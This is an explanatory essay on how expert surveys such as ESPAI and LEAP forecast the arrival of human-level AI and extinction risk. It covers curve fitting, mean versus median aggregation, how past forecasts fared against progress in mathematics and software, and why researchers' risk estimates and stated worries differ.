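The 2023 ESPAI forecast of 2047 for HLMI combines the answers of 1,714 people. Grace and colleagues turned each person's answers into a curve, averaged the curves, and took the year when the average reached 50%. Combining the same answers in another way can give a different date.

### From three answers to a curve

Maya, the invented respondent, answered in the fixed-probabilities format. She gave HLMI a 10% chance within 5 years, 50% within 17 and 90% within 60. Her answers don't include a probability for 20 years, which respondents in the other format had to give. To combine everyone's answers, the organisers need a probability from each person for every year.

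They get one by fitting a cumulative curve to each person's three pairs of year and probability. Grace and colleagues take the curves from the gamma family, whose density t years after the survey is

f(t) = t^(k−1) × e^(−t/θ) / (Γ(k) × θ^k)

Here k sets the shape of the density curve, θ stretches it along the time axis, and Γ(k) is a constant that makes the total probability 1. Integrating the density from zero to t gives the cumulative curve. For each respondent, a computer searches for the k and θ that minimize the sum of the squared differences between the cumulative curve and the three stated probabilities.

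A gamma curve has only two adjustable numbers, so it can pass through two points exactly but usually misses the third. A curve that matches Maya's first two answers gives HLMI a chance of more than 97% within 60 years, though she said 90%. Some misses with real respondents are larger. *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* (Adamczewski, 2024) shows a respondent who gave a 90% chance within 150 years, where the fitted curve gave 99.98%. Least squares penalizes this only lightly because the gap is ten percentage points, but the curve cuts the chance that HLMI takes longer than 150 years from 1 in 10 to 1 in 5,000. Adamczewski informally estimated that more than 15% of the fits were extremely poor.

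Epoch AI, a research group that also fits gamma curves to published forecasts, warns that the method has "an important subjective component" and will misstate some of what respondents believe. ESPAI's respondents did not see the curves that the organisers fitted to their answers, so they could not object to them.

### Averaging the curves

The aggregate forecast is the average of all the individual curves:

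F(t) = (1/n) × Σ Fᵢ(t)

In this formula, t is the number of years after the survey, n is the number of respondents, and Fᵢ(t) is the probability that respondent i gives to HLMI arriving within t years. Σ means adding these probabilities over all n respondents, and F(t) is their average.

Suppose three respondents, Priya, Lars and Ruth, give HLMI a 50% chance of arriving within 10, 30 and 100 years, respectively. To keep the arithmetic simple, their curves are exponential, which is the gamma with k = 1. An exponential curve with a median of m years is F(t) = 1 − 2^(−t/m). After 28 years, Priya's probability is 86%, Lars's is 48% and Ruth's is 18%. The average is just over 50%, so the combined forecast gives HLMI a 50% chance of arriving within about 28 years.

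Someone could instead take the middle of the three medians (30 years) or their mean (about 47 years). The table also shows when each curve or summary reaches 20% and 80%.

| | Years to a 20% chance | Years to a 50% chance | Years to an 80% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Priya | 3 | 10 | 23 |
| Lars | 10 | 30 | 70 |
| Ruth | 32 | 100 | 232 |
| Average of the three curves | 7 | 28 | 100 |
| Median of the three dates | 10 | 30 | 70 |
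| Mean of the three dates | 15 | 47 | 108 |

The summaries differ because Ruth's late date affects each of them differently. If she changed her median from 100 years to 1,000, the mean of the medians would jump from 47 to 347 years. The median would stay at 30, since her date would still be the latest. The averaged curve would reach 50% after about 36 years instead of 28. Even if she answered "never", the curve would reach 50% after about 37 years, because the lowest probability she can contribute is zero.

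An answer of "never" has a much larger effect further along the curve. If Ruth stays at zero forever, the average can't rise above two thirds, so it never reaches 80%.

Averaging the dates people give works badly in practice because a few extreme answers can dominate the mean. Adamczewski reports that respondents asked when there would be a 50% chance of HLMI gave a median of 20 years and a mean of 1,310. For a 90% chance, the median was 50 years and the mean was 457,000. Grace and colleagues had recorded "never" as 100 million years, and four such answers among the 875 people given this version of the question would be enough to produce the 457,000-year mean. They found that the choice of 100 million made no real difference to their results, because they average probabilities rather than dates.

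### Adamczewski's reanalysis

Adamczewski reanalysed the 2023 data, varying the choices at each step. He tried two other standard families of curves, the Weibull and the generalised gamma, and a flexible curve of his own design that passes through all three of a respondent's points. He also replaced squared error with log loss, which penalises confident errors much more heavily. None of these alternatives changed the aggregate forecast much.

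He did not fully understand why, since the bad fits followed a pattern, but he noted that most fits had been acceptable. The pattern may be part of the explanation. When a gamma curve missed one of the three points, it was always the 10% or the 90% point, so the errors had little effect on the 50% point, which gives the year that people quote.

Using the median of the curves instead of their mean changed the shape of the forecast a lot but, again, had little effect on the 50% year. On every question he plotted, the median curve started below the mean curve and later overtook it. The same happens in the invented example, where the median takes longer to reach 20% (10 years against 7) but reaches 80% sooner (70 years against 100). The mean curve is flatter because it includes the disagreement between Priya and Ruth, while the median curve is just Lars's curve.

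Adamczewski preferred the median, but he rated his confidence that it was an improvement as "very low". He liked it because taking the median of the probabilities at each year gives the same result as taking the median of the years at each probability. For example, if at least half of the respondents give a probability of 50% or more by a given year, the median probability for that year is at least 50%, and the median date for 50% is no later than that year.

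He also considered the geometric mean of odds, which some forecasting researchers recommend because it gives extreme forecasts more weight. If two people give 1% and 10%, the ordinary average is 5.5% and the geometric mean of odds is 3.2%. If the first person says 0.1% instead, the average only falls to 5.05%, but the geometric mean of odds falls to 1.0%. However, a single answer of exactly 0% or 100% can decide the result for everybody, and many respondents gave such answers. He could have replaced them with less extreme ones, but the forecast would then have depended heavily on which replacements he chose.

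The choice of which answers to combine changed the headline year most. ESPAI's organisers publish separate forecasts for HLMI and FAOL, and respondents put FAOL decades later than HLMI. Adamczewski treated the two questions as different wordings of the same question and pooled the answers, giving each question equal weight.

| Analysis of the 2023 data | 20% chance | 50% chance | 80% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
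| HLMI, mean of gamma curves | 2031 | 2047 | 2110 |
| FAOL, mean of gamma curves | 2051 | 2110 | 2843 |
| Both pooled, median of flexible curves | 2048 | 2073 | 2103 |

His pooled forecast of 2073 is 26 years later than the published date for HLMI. The new curves and the median barely change the 50% year, so pooling must account for most of the difference. His forecast reaches 80% by 2103. An average of the HLMI and FAOL curves would reach 80% between 2110 and 2843, so only the switch to the median can explain the earlier date.

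His rerun of the original method also gave 2110 for FAOL, rather than the published 2116. Grace and colleagues report that small changes to the code and data cleaning moved the 2022 forecast for HLMI from 2059 to 2060. These forecasts are therefore not precise to the year.

Adamczewski argued for pooling the HLMI and FAOL answers because, if readers are going to remember a single number, it should reflect both questions. He looked at 20 articles that cited the survey and found seven that gave a date for either. Six gave only the HLMI date and one gave both. He added that the organisers already pool the fixed-years and fixed-probabilities answers, which also differ a great deal, so they can't object to pooling in principle.

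Respondents may have understood FAOL as something harder than HLMI, in which case the pooled date of 2073 is a forecast of neither. The date also depends on the choice to weight the two questions equally. More than twice as many people answered the HLMI question, so counting every answer once would have pulled the pooled date towards 2047. Pooling is a good correction for readers who have only heard the HLMI date, but the two separate dates are more informative. Adamczewski was only moderately confident in pooling. He was much surer that a summary should show the spread of opinion, and he wanted writers to give two points on the curve, such as 20% by 2048 and 80% by 2103, instead of a single year.

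### Narrow intervals and wide disagreement

ESPAI's graphs show a shaded 95% confidence interval around the averaged curve. To calculate it for the 2016 survey, Grace and colleagues drew 10,000 random samples from their respondents, allowing the same person to appear more than once in a sample. They averaged the curves in each sample and shaded the range that contained 95% of those averages for each year. The interval shows how much the average might have changed if different people from the same pool had happened to respond.

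If 1,714 people answered a survey, and half were certain HLMI would arrive within 20 years while the other half were certain it wouldn't, the average probability would be 50%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 48% to 52%. No one in the survey would think the odds were even, but a reader might take these figures for a near-consensus that they were.

With four times as many respondents, the interval would be half as wide, but the respondents would disagree as much as before. This happened to some extent between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, when the number of respondents to the HLMI question rose from 461 to 1,714. Grace and colleagues say in the caption to their graph that the interval narrowed because the sample was larger, not because the forecasts had converged.

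To show the disagreement, Adamczewski shaded the range that contains the middle half of the individual curves. For 2048, that range runs from a 1% to a 60% chance of automation. A band containing 95% of the curves would cover almost the whole graph. The FAOL answers are fairly close to the invented example, because the probabilities for 2080 and 2100 form one large cluster near zero and another near 100%.

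Some of this spread comes from how the questions were worded and formatted, so Adamczewski accepts that a purist might call expert opinion "undefined or unstable" rather than divided.

The top of his range for 2103 is a 100% chance, so a quarter of the respondents seemed certain about an event 80 years away. This led a commenter under the forum post *experts ai timelines are longer than you have been told* to doubt that the respondents were really experts. But few of them had expressed that certainty. Respondents in the fixed-years format gave their last HLMI probability for 40 years ahead, and 85% of them put it at 95% or lower. Much of the certainty about 2103 must therefore come from extending the curves beyond the last answer, where their shape depends on the person who designed them.

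### Why the mean risk is higher than the median

Respondents' estimates of risk don't need curve fitting, because each person gives one probability. The mean and median of those probabilities can still differ widely. For one of the 2023 questions about human extinction or similar disempowerment, Grace and colleagues report a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2%.

Ten invented answers produce almost the same result: 0%, 0%, 1%, 2%, 5%, 5%, 10%, 20%, 50% and 70%. The median is 5%, and the mean is 16.3%. The two highest answers make up nearly three quarters of the total, and without them the mean would be 5.4%. Low answers can't offset them, because an answer can be at most five points below the median but up to 95 points above it.

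In the 2022 survey, 9% of respondents gave at least a 50% chance to an extremely bad long-run outcome from high-level machine intelligence (Grace 2023, *How bad a future do ML researchers expect?*). Those respondents alone account for at least 4.5 percentage points of the 14% average, or about a third of it. The median was 5%. This is the probability given by the researcher in the middle, and Grace warns against misreading it as the share of researchers who expect disaster.

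The median better describes what a typical researcher thinks. The mean better suits someone who thinks every respondent is equally likely to be right, since it is the probability they would get, on average, by trusting one at random. Grace and colleagues publish both figures for risk, but people usually quote the median. The usual figure for HLMI, though, comes from averaging probabilities. If people treated the extinction question the same way, they would quote 16% instead of 5%.

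The medians of a set of probabilities also may not sum to 100%. In AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023), respondents divided 100% among five possible long-run effects of HLMI, from extremely good to extremely bad. The median answers were 10%, 25%, 20%, 15% and 5%, which sum to only 75%, so they can't be read as one researcher's forecast. The means do sum to 100%, because each person's answers had to.

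## What the surveys say about timelines, and how the forecasts have fared

AI researchers barely changed their forecast for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) between 2016 and 2022, but brought it forward by 13 years in the next 14 months. The table shows the year by which respondents to each survey gave human-level AI a 50% chance of arriving. The LEAP dates apply only if AGI arrives before 2100.

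| Survey | Answers given | Event | Year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Müller and Bostrom | 2012–13 | Machines that do most professions at least as well as a typical human | 2040 (2050 for the most-cited authors) |
| ESPAI 2016 | 2016 | HLMI: machines that do every task better and more cheaply than workers | 2061 |
| Zhang and colleagues | 2019 | Machines that do nearly all economically relevant tasks better than the median paid worker | 2060 |
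| ESPAI 2022 | June–August 2022 | Same as ESPAI 2016 | 2060 |
| ESPAI 2023 | October 2023 | Same as ESPAI 2016 | 2047 |
| LEAP, experts | April–May 2026 | Most of the panel agrees that AGI exists | 2050 |
| LEAP, superforecasters | April–May 2026 | Most of the panel agrees that AGI exists | 2047 |

The first five rows show what researchers thought in the past. Even the latest dates from 2023, less than a year after ChatGPT's release, so journalists who quote 2047 as what AI researchers expect should mention the year of the forecast.

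In the 2023 survey, respondents' forecast for HLMI moved 13 years earlier, but their forecasts for the 32 narrower tasks that appeared in both surveys, such as folding laundry, moved only one year earlier on average. Forecasts for eleven of those tasks moved later. Grace and colleagues also found that 15 of the 18 tasks from the 2016 survey had later dates in the newer surveys.

A single consistent view of progress does not easily explain both changes. ChatGPT may have changed researchers' overall impression of the field more than their opinion of any single task. Some respondents may also have read the tasks very strictly. The organisers kept every task from 2016, even those that AI could arguably do already, and someone who gives a future date for such a task must have a demanding version of it in mind.

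ESPAI's organisers also asked how likely machines were to become vastly better than humans at all professions after HLMI. The median respondent gave a 10% chance of this within two years and a 60% chance within 30 years. A researcher who gave these answers and expected HLMI in 2047 would think such machines unlikely by 2049 but more likely than not by 2077.

People who forecast as a pastime have tended to expect human-level AI earlier than researchers do. Grace and colleagues note that the median date on Metaculus, a website where anyone can submit forecasts, was 2039 in 2023 and 2031 in 2025. Metaculus users choose to take part, and the site defines the event differently from the surveys, so the gap doesn't show that they know something researchers don't.

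### LEAP's question about AGI

The newest date comes from the eighth wave of LEAP, a panel that the Forecasting Research Institute surveys repeatedly. Panellists estimated the probability that more than half of the panel will agree before 2100 that AGI exists, and then gave the year they expected this to happen, if it does.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) defines AGI as a commercially available AI system that, in every mainly non-physical occupation, outperforms a professional at the 90th percentile on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks. The system must also cost no more than five times as much to run as the equivalent human labour.

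Suppose an accountant's job consists of 20 such tasks. The system has to do at least 18 of them better than an accountant who outperforms nine in ten of her colleagues. If her labour costs $60 an hour, the system can cost up to $300 for the work she does in that hour. It must also pass the test for lawyers, translators and every other desk job, so a system that fails in even one occupation is not AGI. A footnote to the institute's post gives a looser summary, in which AGI beats the best humans on "the vast majority" of non-physical work tasks, with no limit on cost.

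LEAP's definition of AGI is easier to meet than ESPAI's HLMI in some ways, since the system doesn't have to wire a house and can cost more than a worker. It is harder in others. ESPAI asks only whether machines could do the work, while LEAP requires a product on the market that a majority of the panel recognises as AGI. If a company releases such a product in 2045 but half the panel disputes it until 2049, the right answer is 2049.

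The median expert gave an 80% chance that the panel will agree before 2100. Assuming it does, the median expert gave a 25% chance by 2039, 50% by 2050 and 75% by 2065. The superforecasters also gave 80%, with a median year of 2047.

Headlines that give 2050 as the date by which experts expect AGI leave out the "if". Multiplying each of the experts' figures by 80% gives the overall chance:

- by 2039: 0.8 × 25% = 20%
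- by 2050: 0.8 × 50% = 40%
- by 2065: 0.8 × 75% = 60%

The overall chance therefore reaches 50% in roughly the late 2050s, though this estimate treats the median answers to two questions as if one person had given both. It is still a fairer figure to compare with ESPAI's 2047, which includes the respondents who doubted that HLMI would ever arrive.

LEAP and ESPAI surveyed different groups, so that comparison doesn't show that experts have become more cautious since 2023. ESPAI's respondents had all published at AI venues. LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025) covers 277 experts, of whom 63 were computer scientists, 57 worked in industry, and 157 were economists or staff at policy think tanks.

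It is also unclear who would settle the question. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP*, the panel is meant to run for three years, so someone would have to extend or reassemble it for a vote in 2050.

The Forecasting Research Institute has run at least two more waves since then. Its *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) covers the ninth, which ended on 10 June, and its *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness* covers the tenth, which ended on 7 July. Neither report gives a new date for AGI.

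### How the same people changed their minds

LEAP had not published an earlier answer to the AGI question, so the date can't be compared with a previous forecast. But in the eighth wave the institute repeated a question from the first wave, in summer 2025, about how large AI's effect on society will be by 2040. Panellists divided their probability among the levels of a scale devised by the forecaster Nate Silver. Level 7 is a technology of the decade, such as credit cards, and level 8 is a technology of the century, such as electricity. Agriculture is at level 9 and the rise of humans is at level 10.

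Among the 264 experts and superforecasters who answered both times, the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89. The public's average barely changed, from 7.18 to 7.25. The superforecasters' average rose about twice as much as the experts', which roughly halved the gap between them.

The averages don't show that individual answers moved in both directions over the nine months. About three quarters of participants stayed within one level of their first answer, while 15% went up by more than one level and 11% went down by more than one.

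The rise may also overstate how much the original panel's views changed, if people who had lost interest in AI were more likely to stop answering.

### Mathematics

Some of the surveys' forecasts about particular achievements can already be checked, unlike forecasts for 2050. The clearest example is mathematics, where AI succeeded decades before most researchers expected.

In the 2023 ESPAI, about 250 people estimated when each of 39 tasks would become feasible. They gave AI an even chance of proving theorems good enough for top mathematics journals within 22 years, or by about 2045, according to VentureBeat's *Survey says there’s a 50% chance AI beats humans at all tasks*. They gave it the same chance of solving long-standing problems, such as the seven Millennium Prize problems, which each carry a million-dollar prize, within 27 years. Respondents expected AI to write a New York Times bestseller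 more than a decade before it could do publishable mathematics.

AI Impacts repeated its survey in December 2024. In July 2025, Katja Grace was still saying that the results "should be out soon", in a comment under the forum post *AI researcher surveys with similar results to Katja Grace*. The published results moved the forecast date for solving a Millennium-type problem later. *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) reports a median of about 2054 among more than 1,000 researchers.

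LEAP's panel was more optimistic. In *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025), the median expert gave a 60% chance that AI would solve or substantially help to solve a Millennium problem by 2040. The experts answered between 18 August and 15 September 2025.

About a year later, in September 2026, OpenAI published a solution to the Millennium problem about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow. Todd notes that AI had also solved hundreds of other open problems by October.

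ESPAI's definition of feasibility makes its respondents' error slightly larger. A task counts as feasible once one of the best-resourced laboratories could do it in less than a year if it chose to, so a problem that a laboratory solved in September 2026 may have been feasible in 2025. Only a year or so earlier, the December 2024 respondents had put it three decades away.

LEAP's 60% is harder to judge because it covers the whole period to 2040. The panel was right that a solution was more likely than not, but one came early in that period. If a panellist had thought a solution equally likely in each remaining year, given that none had come before, her 60% by the end of 2040 would have implied a chance of about 6% in the first twelve months. Events with a 6% chance do happen, so the early solution alone doesn't prove that she was badly informed. ESPAI's respondents are harder to defend because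 they had given dates much further away.

Todd, a LEAP panelist, had given a 7% chance by December 2027, which he calls "woefully off". He had expected a larger gap between hard problems with known answers and problems that need a new idea. In July 2025, Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, was one of the few people to predict the breakthrough. Todd recalls that Gary Marcus, a well-known critic of the AI industry, called the prediction "pure fantasy".

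Researchers probably ranked fiction ahead of mathematics because chatbots in 2023 wrote fluent prose and made mistakes in arithmetic. They may have given too little weight to how easily a computer can check a proof. A model can attempt a problem thousands of times during training and learn from the attempts that pass. A computer has no comparable way to check whether a novel is good, and finding out whether it sells takes months.

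### Software, revenue and the economy

Forecasts for software have also predicted slower progress than occurred. METR, a nonprofit that tests what AI models can do on their own, rates models by the length of the tasks they can complete. It pays skilled professionals to attempt each task and records how long they take. It then fits a curve to each model's results, showing how the chance of success falls as tasks get longer. The 80% time horizon is the task length at which the curve gives the model an 80% chance of success.

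When LEAP's eighth wave opened on 20 April 2026, the longest 80% horizon was 1.5 hours. The median forecasts for the end of the year were 3 hours from the public, 3.4 from the experts and 3.5 from the superforecasters. On 8 May, with the survey still open, METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, which had a horizon of 3 hours and 6 minutes. That was above the public's forecast and 18 minutes short of the experts', with more than seven months to go. In October, Todd judged that his forecast of six hours by the end of the year was on track.

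The panel's forecast for eight-hour tasks looks even more cautious. The median expert gave a 50% chance of reaching an 80% horizon of eight hours by 2030, the median superforecaster by 2028 and the median member of the public by 2037. Going from 3.1 hours to 8 takes about 1.4 doublings, so each doubling would have to take more than three years for the horizon to reach eight hours only at the end of 2030. The best measured horizon had just doubled with the addition of one model, and METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports no sign of exponential growth slowing. Most panellists probably answered before they saw the new result, but even going from the old figure of 1.5 hours to 8 takes fewer than two and a half doublings.

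A three-hour horizon refers to tasks that take people about three hours, and models usually finish them much faster. The tasks are self-contained, have a clear test of success, and come from software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity. METR compares its human times to those of a new hire who doesn't know the project. Models do worse on messier tasks, so a long horizon is weak evidence that AI can replace an experienced employee.

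LEAP's experts made a similar mistake about LiveCodeBench Pro (Hard), a set of difficult programming problems. In late 2025 the median expert expected the best model to solve 14% of them in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 solved 33% within weeks of the survey closing. A comment on the post notes that 33% was only five problems out of 15. Earlier models had solved three of the 15 between them, though none had solved more than one, so the field had advanced less than the jump in the top score suggests.

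Todd compared more of these forecasts with what happened. He had been more optimistic than most of the panel about FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics problems with known answers. He expected a best score of 32% by the end of 2026, but by September the best score was 94%. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to have combined annual revenue of $90 billion by the end of 2026, and the companies reached $100 billion in July.

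He gives two reasons for his errors. In early 2025 he couldn't tell whether the faster progress of the previous year would last, so he guessed halfway between the fast trend and the older, slower one. He also misjudged how benchmark scores grow. Progress that doubles a model's score from 2% to 4% may later double a score from 10% to 20%, rather than raise it only to 12%. Other panellists who extended the scores in a straight line would have predicted too little progress for the same reason.

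Most forecasters, including Todd, had expected no large effect on economic output or employment by now, and Todd finds none. Other forecasts predicted faster progress than occurred. *AI 2027*, a scenario published in 2025, described AI automating its own development and reaching superintelligence during 2027. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), who co-wrote the scenario, found in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* that measurable progress in 2025 had run at about 65% of the scenario's pace. They raised this estimate to about 75% in July 2026. At that pace, something the scenario expected after 12 months takes 16.

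In his comparison, Todd also found that the leaders of AI companies were only a little too optimistic. He suggests that what they expected in six months tended to happen in six to 18. In November 2025, Murphy and colleagues noted that most of LEAP's forecasts fell "far short" of these leaders' warnings about imminent superintelligence. Since then, the leaders' predictions have been more accurate than the panel's on several measures. That is a reason to take their short-term predictions about capabilities seriously, but their prediction of superintelligence has yet to be tested.

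### The 2022 tournament

People chose to write about the cases above, and surprising results attract more attention than dull ones. The Forecasting Research Institute's check of its 2022 tournament is a fairer test because it covers 38 questions, on subjects including AI and climate technology, whose answers were known by mid-2025. Participants made their final forecasts in October 2022, a month before the release of ChatGPT.

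Superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate overall, and both did much better than educated members of the public. Both groups underestimated progress in AI and overestimated improvements in climate technology. They underestimated AI scores on the benchmarks MATH (competition math problems), MMLU (knowledge of many academic subjects) and QuALITY (understanding of long texts).

The superforecasters and the experts tied overall but differed on AI. According to Longterm Wiki's *Forecasting Research Institute*, the superforecasters had given the AI outcomes that happened an average probability of 9.7%, and the experts 24.6%.

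A common way to score such forecasts is the Brier score, the squared difference between the probability and the result, where the result is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower is better. If the event happens, a forecast of 9.7% scores (1 − 0.097)², or 0.82, and a forecast of 24.6% scores 0.57. Both are far worse than the 0.25 that someone would score by always saying 50%.

But these averages leave out the events that didn't happen. When an event doesn't happen, a superforecaster who gave it 9.7% scores 0.01 and an expert who gave it 24.6% scores 0.06 (lower is better), so habitually giving low probabilities helps. If only one in six events with these forecasts had happened, the two groups would have scored almost equally well. The averages show that the superforecasters were more surprised by AI's progress, but not that they were worse forecasters in general.

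The result weakens one argument for trusting superforecasters over AI experts about the future of AI. Superforecasters built their record on other subjects, mainly geopolitics, where assuming that things will continue much as before usually works. The same assumption leads to errors in a field that changes as quickly as AI.

### From near-term accuracy to 2050

The long-range dates may be too late as well, but that depends on whether forecasters misjudged the speed of the whole process or only part of it. Suppose a panellist in 2026 expects AGI in 2050, 24 years away, and learns that progress she had expected to take two years took only one. If she thinks she has misjudged the speed of the whole process, she should halve the remaining wait and expect AGI in 2038.

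She could also keep her date. LEAP's definition requires AI to succeed in every non-physical occupation, so the date depends on the slowest one. Perhaps she expected AI to master programming and mathematics early and thought the last few occupations would take most of the time, because their work depends on knowing colleagues, clients and the history of a project. The benchmarks mostly measure the work AI masters fastest, so a high score on FrontierMath is little evidence of when AI will master the rest.

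The economic forecasts fit her reasoning. If faster progress on tests had led directly to machines that could do whole jobs, large effects on employment should have begun to appear. They haven't, but this is only moderate evidence, since companies take time to adopt a technology even when it works.

Counting the failed forecasts also overstates the evidence. Forecasters who didn't foresee how well larger models would perform were bound to be wrong about MATH, MMLU and QuALITY together, so those three misses are closer to one mistake than to three. The errors also haven't all been in the same direction. *AI 2027* predicted progress that was too fast by about a quarter.

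Even so, the errors should move the dates somewhat earlier. Someone who still forecasts 2050 after being surprised by AI's revenue and its progress in mathematics and programming has to believe that none of this has made the remaining obstacles smaller. That is possible, but the ESPAI respondents who expected AI to solve Millennium problems in the 2050s evidently thought mathematics was one of those obstacles.

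The Forecasting Research Institute hopes to do better by finding the panellists who were most accurate on settled questions and looking at what they expect on the others. This should help separate careful forecasters from careless ones. But when almost all the surprises are of faster progress than expected, people who predicted fast progress will score highest, whether they had good reasons or were simply enthusiastic. Telling those two groups apart will take questions on which the enthusiasts turn out to be wrong.

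LEAP's date of 2050 comes from answers that panellists gave by 11 May 2026, four months before the Navier–Stokes solution. Asking them the same question again would show how much the year's mathematical results changed their minds.

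## What the surveys say about risk

In the 2023 ESPAI, the median AI researcher gave a 5% chance that AI would cause human extinction or permanently disempower humanity. In mid-2024, a team at University College London asked AI researchers to name the one thing that worried them most about AI, and about 3% named existential risk. These results give different impressions of how seriously researchers take extinction, mostly because the questions were different, and people can think a disaster is possible without worrying about it more than anything else.

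### Four questions about the worst outcomes

All ESPAI respondents divided 100% among five long-run effects of high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), assuming that it will exist at some point. The organisers' example of an extremely bad effect was human extinction. Each respondent also answered one of three questions about extinction or similar disempowerment. Grace and colleagues report these results for 2023:

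| What respondents gave a probability for | Answers | Median | Share giving at least 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| An extremely bad long-run effect, assuming HLMI exists | 2,704 | 5% | 38% |
| "Future AI advances" causing extinction or disempowerment | 1,321 | 5% | 47% |
| "Human inability to control future advanced AI systems" causing it | 661 | 10% | 51% |
| Future AI advances causing it within the next 100 years | 655 | 5% | 41% |

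Respondents gave higher probabilities to extinction from losing control of AI than to extinction from AI in general, even though the first is a case of the second and so can't be more likely. None of them contradicted themselves, because different people answered each version, and in groups of this size chance alone would produce a four-point gap about one time in ten. Describing how a disaster would happen may also have raised the estimates by making it easier to imagine. The jump in the median from 5% to 10% exaggerates the difference, because people tend to answer in round numbers and the median can move from one to the other as soon as the share giving at least 10% passes one half.

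The averages differ more. On average, respondents put the chance of an extremely bad effect from HLMI at 9% and the chance of AI causing extinction or disempowerment at 16.2%. One would expect the HLMI figure to be higher, since that question assumes very capable AI and also covers terrible futures in which people survive and stay in charge. The more likely explanation seems to be that people give the worst outcome a lower percentage when they have to divide 100% among five outcomes than when they fill in a single blank. Another possibility is that some respondents think weaker AI could destroy humanity before HLMI exists.

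No one group of researchers accounts for these results. The median estimate of the chance of extinction or disempowerment was 5% in both universities and industry, and 10% among people who had studied in Asia as undergraduates. Among all respondents, 58% put the chance of an extremely bad effect at 5% or more, compared with 56% of those with 10,000 or more citations and 48% of those with at least 20 years in their field.

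Kauk (2026) points out in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* that individual answers ranged from 0% to 100%. Kauk put the same question to 241 language models and got a median of 10%, with nine in ten estimates between 3.5% and 15.8%. The models have probably learned from much of the same public writing about AI risk, so their agreement doesn't make them better forecasters.

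### Hope and fear in the same answers

A researcher can give disaster a 5% chance and still be optimistic overall. In the 2023 ESPAI, 68% of respondents thought good outcomes from HLMI more likely than bad ones. Of these optimists, 48%, or about a third of all respondents, gave at least a 5% chance to an extremely bad outcome. Among the pessimists, 59% gave at least a 5% chance to an extremely good outcome. Altogether, 64% of respondents gave some probability to both extremes.

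They were similarly divided about the speed of AI progress. When asked what rate over the next five years would make them most optimistic for humanity, 35% chose a slower rate than the current one, 27% the current rate and 39% a faster one. A researcher who fears extinction might still want faster progress, perhaps because she expects AI to cure diseases.

Of the 671 respondents who were asked, 55% said people's concerns about future AI risks were due to misunderstandings of AI research, either almost entirely or to a large extent. They may have been thinking of the general public rather than their colleagues, so this doesn't necessarily conflict with their own answers about extinction.

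Between 2022 and 2023, researchers moved their forecast for high-level machine intelligence 13 years earlier but became slightly less worried about its effects. The average probability they gave to an extremely bad effect fell from 14% to 9%, and the share giving at least 10% fell from 48% to 38%. The median stayed at 5%, the same as in 2016. The median for an extremely good effect changed more, falling from 20% in 2016 to 10% in 2022.

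### What worries researchers most

O'Donovan and colleagues analysed responses from 4,260 researchers. A combined 87% thought AI's benefits either outweighed its risks or equalled them, and 9% thought the risks were greater.

The team asked researchers what worried them most and received 3,718 written answers. In *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*, Karanam describes reading and sorting them by hand. The most common worries were malicious use (10.6%), misuse (9.9%), misinformation (8.8%) and jobs (7.1%). About 126 people (3.4%) named existential risk, and 1.4% said that nothing worried them.

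The 3.4% depends partly on how the team defined its categories. It counted "alignment and control" (4.0%) and "disempowerment" (1.0%) separately, although ESPAI's extinction questions cover permanent disempowerment and one of them is about losing control. Combining the three categories would give between 4% and 8.4%, depending on how many answers the team placed in more than one, so more than nine in ten researchers would still have a different greatest worry. Someone who wrote "malicious use" could also have been thinking of an engineered virus that kills everyone, and Karanam notes that few respondents described a specific misuse. But someone worried about alignment may have had in mind nothing worse than a hospital relying on a faulty program.

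Researchers' answers varied more with their beliefs about AGI than with their employers. The share naming existential risk was about the same in universities and companies. But among researchers who thought AGI inevitable, about half the sample, 5% named existential risk or alignment, compared with 1% of the others. The others were more likely to name hype (10% against 2%).

### How both results can be true

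Nadia, a hypothetical researcher, thinks there is a 5% chance that AI will eventually cause human extinction. She is also almost sure that faked videos will distort elections in the next few years. She would give the 5% figure if ESPAI's organisers asked her for the probability of extinction. But if the London team asked for her greatest worry, she would write "misinformation", because she expects it soon and has already seen it happen. The team couldn't tell from this whether extinction was her second worry or her tenth, and if every researcher ranked it second, nobody would name it.

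The contrast doesn't come mainly from the two teams having surveyed different people, because ESPAI, the source of the 5% median, also found researchers more concerned about deepfakes than about AI escaping control. In 2023, 1,345 of its respondents rated how much concern eleven scenarios deserved over the next thirty years. Of these, 86% thought false information, such as deepfakes, deserved substantial or extreme concern, and 79% thought the same of manipulation of public opinion. When Grace and colleagues ranked the scenarios by how many people chose extreme concern, a catastrophe caused by a powerful AI system with the wrong goals came seventh.

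A 5% chance that eight billion people die amounts to 400 million expected deaths, far more than deepfakes are likely to cause. Anyone who believed the 5% and ranked worries by expected deaths would put extinction first. Perhaps many respondents used 5% loosely to mean "unlikely", which would fit the London result.

But people don't usually rank their worries this way. Nearly everyone is sure they will die one day, but if a stranger asked what worried them most, few would mention it rather than their rent or their children. The London result is good evidence that few researchers dwell on extinction, but only weak evidence about how likely they think it is.

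O'Donovan and colleagues present their 3% as a corrective to the AI safety field's emphasis on long-term, speculative risks. The figure is a fair account of what researchers have on their minds, but it doesn't measure how many think AI could cause extinction. Nor does ESPAI show that half the profession is alarmed. Asking the same people both questions would show how many researchers are like Nadia.

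### Tools, agents and unfamiliar ideas

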